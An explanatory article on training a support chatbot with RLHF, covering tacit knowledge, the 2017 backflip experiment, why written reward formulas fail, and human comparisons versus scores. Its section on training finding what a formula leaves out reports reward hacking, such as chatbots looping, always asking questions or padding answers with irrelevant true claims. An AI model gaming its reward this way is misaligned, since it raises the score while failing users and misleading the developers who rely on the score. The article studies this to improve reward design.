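# Training a support chatbot to a standard people can recognise but cannot write as a reward function

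## What does it mean to recognise a good support reply without being able to specify it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and most current chatbots, on people's judgements of what it writes. Developers use it when people can tell good output from bad but nobody can write a formula that does the same. For example, a company with a customer support chatbot will usually want the replies to be accurate, concise and warm. Its staff can often tell within seconds whether a reply is good enough to send. But ordinary reinforcement learning needs a rule that a computer can use to score any reply, and the staff don't have one.

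### Three replies about a broken lamp

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp has arrived with its glass shade in pieces, and asks for the money back. Company policy allows a refund once the customer sends a photo of the damage. The chatbot might send any of these:

- Reply A: "I'm sorry your lamp arrived broken. Reply to this message with a photo of the damage and we'll refund you. A quick snap on your phone is all we need."
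- Reply B: "Oh no, I'm so sorry! It's heartbreaking to open a parcel you've been looking forward to and find it in pieces. Please don't worry about a thing. We'll refund you in full today, and there's nothing more you need to do. Thank you so much for your patience and kindness."
- Reply C: "Send a photo. We will then refund you."

Most readers who know the photo rule will probably put A first before they have worked out why. Accuracy here means that whatever the reply states about the order and the company's rules is true, and that it promises nothing the policy forbids. B is inaccurate because it promises money without a photo, so someone at the company will later have to break either the promise or the policy. Concision means that the reply contains only what the customer needs to know about what happens next. Well over half of B's fifty words are sympathy and thanks. Warmth means that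 the customer can tell from the wording that someone has registered the trouble and wants to put it right. C has no such wording.

These reasons are sound, but they don't settle the next case. A is probably better for its last sentence, about the snap on the phone, because it makes the request for evidence sound easy instead of suspicious. But the sentence gives the customer almost no information, and a strict editor would cut it. How many more sentences like that could A carry before it dragged? Would a customer whose replacement lamp had also arrived broken need a longer apology? If B did ask for the photo, would it beat C? A human support agent could answer each of these questions by looking at the actual replies, but would struggle to write a rule that gives the same answers.

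Readers can recognise a good reply on sight only if they already know the relevant facts, because the reply itself shows its length and tone but not whether it is accurate. A reader who had never heard of the photo rule might well prefer B, and so might the customer.

### Recognising, producing and specifying

Recognising a good reply, writing one and specifying what makes it good are separate abilities. A supervisor may see at once that C is too curt, yet write something just as curt late in a long shift. An experienced support agent may write replies like A all day without being able to explain how. Neither can necessarily give a programmer a rule for identifying good replies.

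The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of knowledge that people cannot put into words, which he called tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) treated practical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and acts of recognition, such as knowing a face, as two closely related kinds of it. He pointed out that any description of an acquaintance fits millions of other people, yet we recognise the acquaintance at a glance. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that likeness served only as one clue among others. His explanation was that we attend to the whole and rely on the parts without attending to them. On that account, a reader of reply A attends to how the message would come across, and relies on word choice, order and length while hardly noticing them.

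Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, wrote out the rule for staying upright on a bicycle: a rider moving at speed *v* who tips by an angle *α* must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to *v*²/*α*. Cyclists learn to ride without memorising this formula and cannot state it. Similarly, the staff's tacit knowledge of a company's standard for a good reply doesn't rule out a formula for that standard, but it does make asking them a poor way to find one.

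Polanyi held that knowledge we cannot specify is taught through practice on examples, under a teacher's supervision. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in a lung X-ray, and a textbook's list of symptoms is no use to them until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. The teacher points out instances, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common. Training a chatbot on people's judgements works the same way, with a learning program in place of the pupil. But Polanyi was writing about human pupils, and only experiment can show whether a program learns the pattern the teacher meant.

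*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence of how much experts leave out when they describe their own standard. It studies maths tutoring, where a reply to a child's mistake has to be both right and kind, much as a support reply does. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and written a three-step account of how they respond. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations that included expert tutors' replies, and had it extract its own decision steps. When GPT-4o then wrote new replies using each set of steps, those based on the conversations scored about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale than those based on the experts' account. The gap was widest for "caring", at 0.45 points, and not statistically clear for usefulness. The experts' account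 listed encouraging the student as one of ten options under a single step, while the steps drawn from the conversations had the tutor acknowledge the student's effort at the start and offer encouragement at the end. Human novices who trained briefly on those steps also came closer to the experts' scores, again mainly in caring.

These differences are small, and GPT-4o was scoring replies it had written itself, although eight human tutors also rated a sample of forty. If the result holds up, it suggests that warmth is what practitioners are most likely to leave out when they write down a standard. It also counts against the idea that tacit knowledge can't be put into words, since a language model described what the tutors had not.

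Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure the same thing on a far larger scale. They collected 317 million real-world verdicts, such as prizes, acceptances and upvotes, on 2.8 million texts in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. For each task they built three predictors. The first used programs that run fixed checks, the second added written criteria applied by a language model, and the third learned directly from the texts and verdicts. They used the third predictor's advantage over guessing as their measure of the total shared preference. Programs alone captured between 13% and 80% of it, depending on the field. Adding written criteria raised the share to at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, though individual tasks in coding and mathematics fell into the seventies.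 In humour, fiction and academic peer review, it was between 61% and 85%.

Spangher and colleagues say only that the other explanations they tested don't account for the remainder; they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. They didn't study customer support, but if it resembles the fields they did study, a company could put most of its quality standard into words and much less of it into a program. A standard written in words is not yet a reward function, because an instruction like "Be warm without gushing" relies on the reader already knowing what gushing looks like.

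### What training needs from the company

A language model writes a reply one piece at a time, where each piece is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, based on the customer's message and what it has written so far. After "I'm sorry your", the word "lamp" might get a high probability, "order" a lower one and "bicycle" almost none. The software picks a piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The model calculates the probabilities using millions or billions of internal numbers, which earlier training on large amounts of text has set. Because the picking is random, the same complaint about the lamp can produce A one time and B another.

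Reinforcement learning changes those internal numbers so that some replies become more likely and others less. The model being trained is called the policy model. (A "policy" here is a way of choosing the next action, not a company rule.) The policy model writes a reply, a reward function gives it a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward function gave A 0.9, C 0.5 and B 0.1, then after many rounds with many different customer messages, the chatbot would write more replies like A and fewer like B. Because training has access only to the scores, and not to what the company wanted, swapping the scores for A and B would just as efficiently produce a chatbot that promises refunds it shouldn't.

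In a video game, the score can serve as the reward function. Support has no such score, and a handwritten formula based on word counts and polite phrases soon rewards the wrong replies. Staff can't score every reply themselves, because training produces far more than they could read, but they can judge a sample. People who judge replies to produce training or test data are called annotators, and they may be the company's own support agents or raters hired for the job. RLHF relies mainly on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two replies to the same customer message and picks the better one. A separate program learns from many comparisons to give each reply a score that fits the annotators' choices, and those scores are then used as the reward.

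### The backflip of 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this method into modern machine learning with an experiment that did not involve language. The collaboration between researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind aimed to train software on tasks where people can "only *recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Others had already trained programs on human ratings and rankings, mostly in much simpler settings. One of the new tasks was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. No human trainer has a body like Hopper's, so nobody could show it what to do.

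The robot began with random movements. From time to time the software showed a person two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and the person chose the one that looked more like a backflip, marked a tie, or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to assign rewards that fitted the choices so far, and ordinary reinforcement learning trained the robot to maximise that reward. Later clips showed the improved robot. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and go straight into the next one. It had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, so the person had seen only a small fraction of its behaviour.

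The researchers also tried the usual way. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that went with the paper, they spent two hours writing their own reward function for the same trick. In plain notation it reads

reward = *b* × (1 + 0.3*h* + 0.1*p* + 0.05*s*),

where *b* is the speed of backward rotation, *h* the robot's height, *p* a measure of how hard the motors push in the direction the joints are already moving, and *s* the speed of its backward drift. The formula worked, in that the robot did flip. But the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant" than the one that came from comparisons. No term in the formula stands for elegance, and it isn't obvious what such a term would be.

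The contrast is striking, but it has little support. The researchers made the backflip comparisons, judged which flip looked better, and published a pair of animations as evidence. Because the behaviour was new, they had no independent score to check it against. The paper's other experiments could be checked because they used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the learning program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed, and on Qbert the program trained on human choices never got past the first level. The contractors who made most of those choices worked partly from a short written guide to what counted as better in each task.

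In later work, *Preference Transformer (2023)* reports a double backflip by the same simulated robot, learned from 300 comparisons. The learned reward had to take earlier moments into account, because counting rotations requires some memory of the first. A version that scored each moment separately failed to learn the double backflip.

However, the 2017 backflip is one demonstration in a simulator and is not evidence about chatbots. Everything that matters about a backflip is visible in a clip of a second or two, but an annotator who doesn't know the refund policy will miss the worst fault in reply B.

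## Why does a written formula for accuracy, concision and warmth fail?

Suppose a programmer at the lamp company tries to write the reward function anyway. She gives accuracy, concision and warmth a term each and adds them up:

reward = *w* × (share of claims supported by company policy) + warmth − 0.01 × words.

Warmth is scored from 0 to 1, each word subtracts 0.01 points, and the weight *w* sets how much accuracy counts. She has no way to compute warmth yet, so she estimates it herself, giving reply A 0.5 and reply B 1.0.

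Reply A, which apologises briefly and asks for a photo, has 30 words and makes no false claims. Reply B, which is effusive and promises a refund without a photo, has 50 words. On a generous count it makes five claims, and policy contradicts only one of them, that the customer has nothing more to do. With *w* = 1, A scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 and B scores 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.3, so B wins despite its false promise. She then raises *w* to 3, and A wins by 3.2 to 2.9, as it would with any *w* above 1.5.

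This repair works only because B makes a false promise. If B instead spent ten more words asking for the photo and kept all its gushing, it would score *w* + 0.4 against A's *w* + 0.2, and win whatever the value of *w*.

A customer's smart lamp won't connect to the home wifi, and the fix has six steps. One reply explains all six in 120 words, with a warmth of 0.5. Another is an eight-word apology with a link to the help page, with a warmth of 0.8. Neither contains anything false, so both get *w* for accuracy. The full answer scores *w* + 0.5 − 1.2 = *w* − 0.7, and the apology scores *w* + 0.8 − 0.08 = *w* + 0.72. The apology wins by 1.42 whatever *w* is. Removing the length penalty wouldn't help, because the apology would still win by 0.3. The programmer could add a term for completeness worth more than 1.42 points, but then someone would have to list the steps for every possible problem.

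The formula fails for four reasons. It measures each quality crudely. It assumes that the right amount of each is the same in every case. Its weights represent trade-offs that nobody has worked out. And because training pushes the chatbot toward high scores, the chatbot tends to exploit whatever the formula leaves out.

### Crude measures

The accuracy term is a fraction, so padding can raise it. Suppose B gains five true remarks of four words each, such as "We also sell bulbs". Nine of its ten claims now have support, and its score at *w* = 3 rises from 2.9 to 3.0, even though the false promise is still there and the reply is longer and less relevant. The fraction also treats all claims alike, so a mistake about opening hours lowers the score as much as a mistake about money.

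Warmth is harder to capture in a formula. A program could look for polite phrases. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used a list of them, including "please", "thanks", "no worries" and "I'm sorry", to describe how their chatbots had come to talk. The list worked well enough for that, and they didn't train on it, but it would be a hopeless reward for support replies. It finds one phrase in A ("I'm sorry") and only one in B ("please"), because B's "I'm so sorry" has an extra word and its "Thank you" isn't "thanks". The curt reply C would score the same as both if it started with "Please". A longer list would catch these cases but miss others, and A's friendliest line, the one about a quick snap on the phone, contains no polite phrase. A program that learned from examples of warm and cold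 replies would probably do better, but it wouldn't be a written formula.

Summarising offers a direct test of what happens when a crude score becomes the target. Researchers have long graded summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of a human-written summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from models trained to imitate human-written ones, ROUGE matched the annotators' choice about 57% of the time. When both came from a better model trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Reward models trained on annotators' comparisons matched the annotators' choice between the better model's summaries 62% of the time.

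They also tried optimising ROUGE. A model wrote several summaries of each post, and a program kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of summaries to choose from grew, quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. This shows that a score can agree with people slightly more often than chance and still be a poor thing to maximise. ROUGE is an all-purpose score, though, so the result doesn't show how well a formula written for the task would have done.

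### The right amount depends on the case

Even a perfect measure of length or warmth would not determine how much of either a reply should have. A penalty of a hundredth of a point per word is about right for the broken lamp but far too harsh for the six-step fix. Stiennon and colleagues had the same problem with summaries, where the best length may depend on how much the reader values coverage. They largely avoided it by using only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A support team can't restrict its data this way because it has to answer whatever problems customers bring.

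The programmer could set a word allowance for each type of message, say 40 words for a refund and 150 for a technical fix. This would help, but the right length also depends on the customer. Someone who has already tried the first four steps of a six-step fix needs only the last two, and will be annoyed to get all six. Ten yes-or-no facts about a customer, such as whether this is a second complaint, give 1,024 combinations. She wouldn't need a rule for each combination, but she would need to know which facts change the effect of which others.

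The formula also gives a higher score for any increase in warmth, so B earns points for gushing. The programmer could instead penalise distance from an ideal level, using a term such as −(warmth − 0.5)². But 0.5 is only her guess for a customer with a broken lamp. A reply to someone writing about flowers for a parent's funeral would need a different number, which the programmer would also have to find.

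### Weights that nobody knows

Adding the terms together commits the company to fixed trade-offs between accuracy, concision and warmth. At *w* = 3, going from no supported claims to only supported claims offsets 300 extra words, and the difference in warmth between A and B offsets 50. Few support agents could say whether those trade-offs are right, or would see why the question matters.

The programmer moved *w* from 1 to 3 only because she already knew that A was the better reply. From that one judgement, she could work out that *w* had to be above 1.5. If the staff also prefer C, which is cold but honest, to B, then *w* has to be above 2.9 (assuming C's eight words score 0 for warmth). She is now working out the weights from people's judgements about pairs of replies, and a program could easily do this for her.

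Professional researchers run into the same difficulty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a language model to make fewer false statements in long answers. In plain notation, their reward was

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0),

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that a web search supports. The first term is close to the lamp company's accuracy term. The second rewards detail, and the third depends on an AI judge, a language model that here compared the new answer with one from the model before training.

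Changing *λ* alone, with *μ* fixed at 0.1, produced noticeably different models. With *λ* at 0, answers averaged 29.0 supported claims, and in a separate evaluation GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's answers 54.4% of the time. At 0.01 the figures were 32.8 claims and 51.8%, and at 0.1 they were 44.2 claims and 45.7%. Chen and colleagues considered both 0 and 0.01 reasonable, depending on whether one prefers direct answers or extra detail. Someone has to make that choice before the reward function is complete, so the function can't be used to make it.

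Leaving a term out to avoid the choice can make the chatbot worse. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) describes a chatbot that passes on information in conversation, with separate rewards for coverage and coherence. Training on coverage alone made it so incoherent that it did worse than the system it was meant to improve on, and training on coherence alone made it less informative. It needed both rewards, and it gave up some coverage for much better coherence.

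### Training finds what the formula leaves out

A formula may correctly rank every reply its author can think of and still fail in training. The policy model produces replies the author would never have thought to test, and training reinforces any that score well. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. Rewards learned from people's judgements can also be hacked, but a handwritten formula is usually easier to exploit.

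*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) describes a chatbot trained to keep conversations from ending after a few lines. It had learned to talk from film subtitles, and two copies of it then practised on each other. The researchers wrote three rewards. The first, weighted 0.25, favoured lines that were unlikely to draw a dull answer, based on a list of eight such as "I have no idea". The second, also weighted 0.25, penalised a speaker for repeating the sense of their own previous line. The third, weighted 0.5, favoured lines that fitted the conversation so far.

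The formula worked much better for whole conversations than for single replies. Judges who read five-turn conversations preferred the new chatbot's in 72% of cases and the earlier model's in 12%. On single replies, the new chatbot won only 40% to 36%, with the rest tied. Some of the practice conversations also went in circles, with the two copies repeatedly asking each other's name and age. The penalty for repetition compared each line only with the same speaker's previous line, so it missed this loop, in which neither speaker said the same thing twice in a row. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but they concluded from the errors they saw that a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation" and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

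Jaques and colleagues took up part of that suggestion three years later. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website for open-ended chat and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot responses. Then they wrote a reward with seven weighted signals. Five came from the user's side of the conversation: how positive the user sounded, whether their mood improved, how much they typed, how long they stayed, and how often they typed "ha". The other two rewarded responses for being close in meaning to the user's message and for containing a question. A response earned half a point for a question word such as "what" or "where", and another half for a question mark.

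The researchers trained new chatbots on this reward, and 90 paid workers chatted with them and gave 718 sets of ratings on seven-point scales. One version, trained only to maximise the reward, asked a question in every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always used the full 30 tokens available. Workers rated its quality at 1.87 out of 7. Versions that were also penalised for straying from the original model's language scored between 2.33 and 2.60, and wrote in a plausible, rather cheerful style.

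Even those versions got no better ratings for quality than the original model, which had none of this training, although they drew more of the rewarded reactions from users. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to rewards that didn't fully cover what makes a good conversation. They also noticed that the version which collected the most reward in its ten best conversations had lower ratings than other versions, and concluded that the reward was "not a perfect proxy" for human judgements of quality. The differences between those versions are well within the margin of error, so the comparison with the original model is stronger evidence. A chatbot trained only on how positive users sounded also got slightly higher ratings than a comparable one trained on all seven signals. That difference is within the margin of error too, but there is no sign that the extra six signals helped.

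These models were small by current standards and struggled to write sensible English. More capable models write fluently, so their exploits are harder to spot. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, somebody asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about the subject, so the answer was nearly all true but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

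In later tests by Chen and colleagues, training on the accuracy term alone raised the average share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, yet GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the reward for detail raised the share to 74.5% but cut the preference rate to 36.9%. The model improved on both things it was rewarded for, while its answers got worse. Combining accuracy with the AI judge's verdict gave good results on both measures, with 68.1% of claims supported and a preference rate of 54.4%. But that reward depends on a language model choosing the better of two answers, so it is far from a written formula. Chen and colleagues had no human raters, so the evidence that answers improved also depends on another language model's judgment.

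It may also be fragile. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this method and four others and applied each to the same small model to compare them fairly. Apart from two results on long answers, none of the five significantly beat the original model. With their version of Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of the biographies the model wrote contained true but irrelevant claims. They ran only a tenth of the original training, so this isn't a refutation. Another of the five methods used a reward designed for short factual questions, and the resulting model tended to give one-word answers to questions that called for several paragraphs, which would score very highly for concision if it were measured by word count.

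### The case for written rewards

Some parts of support have right answers that a program can check. In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) trained a small chatbot for a simulated bank. Customers described their problems in their own words, perhaps as "something odd on my statement", and the chatbot had to choose one of six software tools, such as the one for disputing a charge. It gained 0.5 points for output in a valid format and lost 3 for output that the software couldn't parse. It gained 1 point for choosing the right tool, and lost 1 for a wrong tool, 1.5 for an invented one and 1.2 for skipping the identity check. A second language model played the customers and was rewarded for misleading the chatbot.

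By the end, the chatbot chose the right tool in all the test scenarios, up from 75%, and looked up the customer's account first in 83%, up from 58%. The share that met every requirement rose from 25% to 50%. The chatbot improved without annotators judging its replies.

These are the results one would hope for from explicit rewards, since whether the chatbot picked the right tool doesn't depend on how nicely it writes. But there were only twelve test scenarios, so the doubling amounts to three more passes. The share of outright failures stayed at 33%, though the chatbot now failed on procedure and conversation quality instead of tool choice. In addition to the rewards computed by code, an AI judge added or subtracted up to two points at the end of each conversation. Narayanan and colleagues had checked this judge on 38 conversations against another language model, not against people. They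 say they chose the weights "pragmatically" and leave it to later work to test how much the results depend on them.

Perhaps people are also better at writing reward functions than engineers assume. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with fifteen people, most of whom had no training in AI. The participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, blocks being stacked, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and keep its battery charged. They then tried to specify what they had seen in two ways. To specify a goal, they picked the facts that should be true at the end. To specify a reward function, they filled in a grid of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true, and a program worked out which behaviour would score highest.

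The researchers were surprised that 47% of the reward functions produced the right behaviour, compared with 18% of the goals. When new videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, the goals improved and the two methods performed about equally well. Another fifteen people looked at finished specifications and picked the behaviour that would follow, and were right more than 90% of the time with either kind. But people found reward functions harder work and spent nearly twice as long on them.

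Rani and colleagues have a fair case that non-experts handle rewards about as well as goals, but more than half of the reward functions in the main study were wrong. The participants also had a lot of help that the lamp company's staff would lack. Each task came with a list of six or seven facts, every fact was plainly true or false, and the video showed exactly one correct result. Nobody can give the staff such a list for what makes an apology warm. The researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to more complex tasks. Checking a customer's identity before discussing the account is quite like moving a suitcase, but judging whether a reply sounds grudging is a different kind of task.

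### What a company can write as code

Code is better at checking what the chatbot does than how it words things. A program can check that the chatbot looked up the account, called the right tool and issued no refund without a photo on file. It can also check a few things about the text, such as whether a link works, an order number exists or the refund amount matches the price paid.

For most of these checks, a failure should block the reply or give it the lowest possible reward, rather than count as one term in a sum, because no amount of warmth makes up for a skipped identity check. Chen and colleagues do this with badly formatted answers, which get −1 whatever they contain. With a similar rule for promises that break the refund policy, B would lose to A at every value of *w*. But B makes its promise in ordinary prose ("there's nothing more you need to do"), and only a person or program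 that understands the sentence can recognise that it breaks the photo rule. Code can therefore check only part of a reply's accuracy. A language model can compare the reply's claims with the company's policy documents, as long as the documents are up to date and the model interprets both correctly.

A program can reject a 400-word reply about a refund as too long, but it can't easily determine whether a particular customer needs 30 words or 60. Warmth and relevance are even harder to check. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the scoring in roughly this way when training a model to write factual answers. Code checks the format and penalises excessive length, a checklist prepared beforehand covers the facts, and a reward model learned from people's preferences scores readability and general quality. A support company could do much the same, but it would first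 have to collect its staff's judgements of actual replies.

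## Is it easier to compare two replies than to score one?

The lamp company could collect those judgements by asking its staff to score replies out of ten. It could use each score directly as a reward, and could tell from a low score that a reply wasn't fit to send. But each person has their own idea of what a given score means, and scores from different people are only comparable if those ideas match.

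Reply A is the brief apology that asks for a photo, and reply B is the effusive one that wrongly promises a refund without it. Suppose a strict annotator would give A a 6 and B a 4, and a lenient annotator would give them 9 and 8. Both think A is better. But to save time, the company shows each reply to only one person. The strict annotator scores A and the lenient one scores B, so B wins 8 to 6, and training on those scores would encourage false promises. Either annotator would have chosen A if the company had shown them both replies and asked which was better.

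The company could try to correct for strictness. If the strict annotator's scores average 5 over many replies and the lenient one's average 8.5, then A is one point above its annotator's average and B is half a point below, so A is ahead again. This works if the annotators have scored similar mixes of replies and each keeps to the same scale throughout. But someone who has just read twenty rude replies may give the curt reply C a higher score, and someone who has watched the chatbot improve for a month may start to expect more. A comparison avoids both problems as long as the shift in standards affects the two replies equally.

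### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the statistics of such choices in 1927, in his law of comparative judgment. He assumed that a thing makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that people choose whichever of two things makes the stronger impression at that moment. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used the law to train software on people's preferences. In plain notation, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

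Φ((*a* − *b*)/*s*), where *s*² = *v*(A) + *v*(B) − 2*c*.

Here *a* and *b* are the average impressions the two replies make, *v*(A) and *v*(B) are the variances of those impressions, and *c* is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The function Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve.

A shared shift does little harm because of the covariance, *c*. Suppose A is one unit better than B and each impression has a variance of 1. If the impressions vary independently, an annotator picks A 76% of the time. If most of the variation comes from the annotator's mood, which moves both impressions the same way, *c* might be 0.75, and the annotator would pick A 92% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF usually uses to turn choices into scores, is based on the same idea but uses a slightly different curve.

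Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 backflip paper, argues for using comparisons in AI training in his Arbital note *Optimizing with comparisons*. He imagined rating a system's actions himself and found that giving a rating "feels really hard", because his judgement depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. Comparing two actions felt much easier. He also pointed out that scores have two conflicting requirements. They must be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, yet consistent enough that random variation doesn't swamp those improvements. If most of a chatbot's replies already deserve an 8, an annotator who wants to reward a slightly better one has to distinguish 8.1 from 8.2 consistently from week to week.

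He expected a system to learn better from people's comparisons than from their scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs would be bad. But he based this on introspection, and a judgement that feels easier to make isn't necessarily more reliable.

### Experiments with both formats

For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned each person to score the items or compare them in pairs. To count errors the same way for both groups, they turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score.

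| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
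| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Slogans and search results have no right answer, so for those tasks the percentages show how often workers disagreed with each other.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah and colleagues found that people make different random errors when they compare two things than when they score them, probably because they don't compare by scoring each one and subtracting. Because the errors differ, scores may do worse than comparisons, even though anyone can turn two scores into a comparison but not the reverse.

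Comparing did better than scoring on all seven tasks, but by very different margins. The advantage was very large for distances, where many people have little sense of the number of miles but can tell which pair of cities is farther apart. It was only two percentage points for slogans, the closest match to support replies because workers judged short pieces of writing for originality, clarity and relevance. The times cover the whole task, and a worker who compares gives one answer for every two items, so the table doesn't show that a single comparison takes less time than a single score.

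*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three pairs of experiments on longer computer-generated texts: Wikipedia introductions, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and descriptions of furniture and faces. In each pair, one group of judges scored texts and another moved a slider to show which of two texts they preferred and how strongly. Each group had 10 judges for the Wikipedia introductions and 22 for the forecasts. For the descriptions, 8 people scored and 28 compared.

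In all three cases, judges agreed more about clarity when they compared texts than when they scored them. On a scale where 1 means that all judges rank the systems identically, agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.72 for Wikipedia, from 0.50 to 0.63 for the forecasts and from 0.47 to 0.57 for the descriptions. Agreement about fluency, meaning how well the text read, hardly changed, and it fell slightly in two of the three cases. Belz and Kow suspected that judges found clarity harder to score. If so, comparisons help most with qualities that are hard to score, but it isn't obvious whether warmth is more like clarity or fluency.

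Their furniture-and-faces experiment also gives a real example of the strict and lenient annotators. Judges scored each description by moving a pointer along an unnumbered bar with only the good and bad ends marked. In the clarity scores, differences between judges explained more of the variation than differences between the systems that wrote the descriptions. But the judges ranked the systems fairly similarly, so much of the disagreement was about how to use the bar.

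Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found much less benefit from comparisons. They asked university students fluent in German and English to judge machine translations of TED talks. Sixteen students scored single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose between pairs, with the option of no preference. The researchers measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting the scores for each student's average and spread raised agreement on them to 0.28, higher than for comparisons.

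The students found comparing slightly easier, rating its ease 5.7 on a ten-point scale, against 4.8 for scoring. They also contradicted themselves less when they compared, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. When Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the least consistent students, agreement rose to 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites these figures as evidence that scores are more reliable, but they come from only eight students who scored and five who compared. The original result, that the two formats are about equally reliable, has better support.

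Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of data. The one trained on adjusted scores tracked translation quality better than the one trained on comparisons, and gave the best results when they used it to improve the translation system. This shows that comparisons don't always make a better training signal, but they had only 800 translations, so it doesn't show what would happen with the much larger collections that companies use now.

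More recently, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, studied professional translators, eight working from Chinese to English and ten from English to German. The translators marked every error in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or just said which of two was better. Agreement on which translation was better, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows:

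| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Just choosing the better of two translations produced barely more agreement than marking errors one translation at a time, but Song and colleagues estimate that it cost about a third less. Marking errors side by side produced the most agreement and made the translators far more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 67% if they saw them together. The single-translation judgements were collected a year before the others, so extra practice may explain some of the difference. In the error-marking formats, a formula computed the scores from the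 errors, so the study doesn't test scores that people choose by feel.

Together, these experiments support a weaker claim than Christiano's. People often find comparing easier than scoring, and comparing removes the effect of some raters being stricter than others. But with text, the gain in agreement ranges from substantial to none, and adjusting the scores can sometimes improve agreement as much.

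### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A score out of ten can give up to 3.3 bits. Errors reduce both figures. If annotators pick the wrong reply one time in five, each comparison gives only about 0.28 bits. Ten replies can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so even an annotator who never made a mistake might need 22 comparisons to find the right order. Ten accurate scores would be enough if there were no ties. Belz and Kow compared every system with every other, so they needed 2.5 times as many judgements for comparison as for scoring in their forecast experiment, and 3.5 times as many in their description experiment.

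Comparisons can make up for this by being less noisy. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from the pooled answers of five workers at a time. For distances between cities, the average squared error was 0.17 from comparisons and 0.33 from scores. For spelling mistakes, the two formats were about equally noisy. Scores had a slightly lower error there, at 0.350 against 0.358, but comparisons still got the order right more often.

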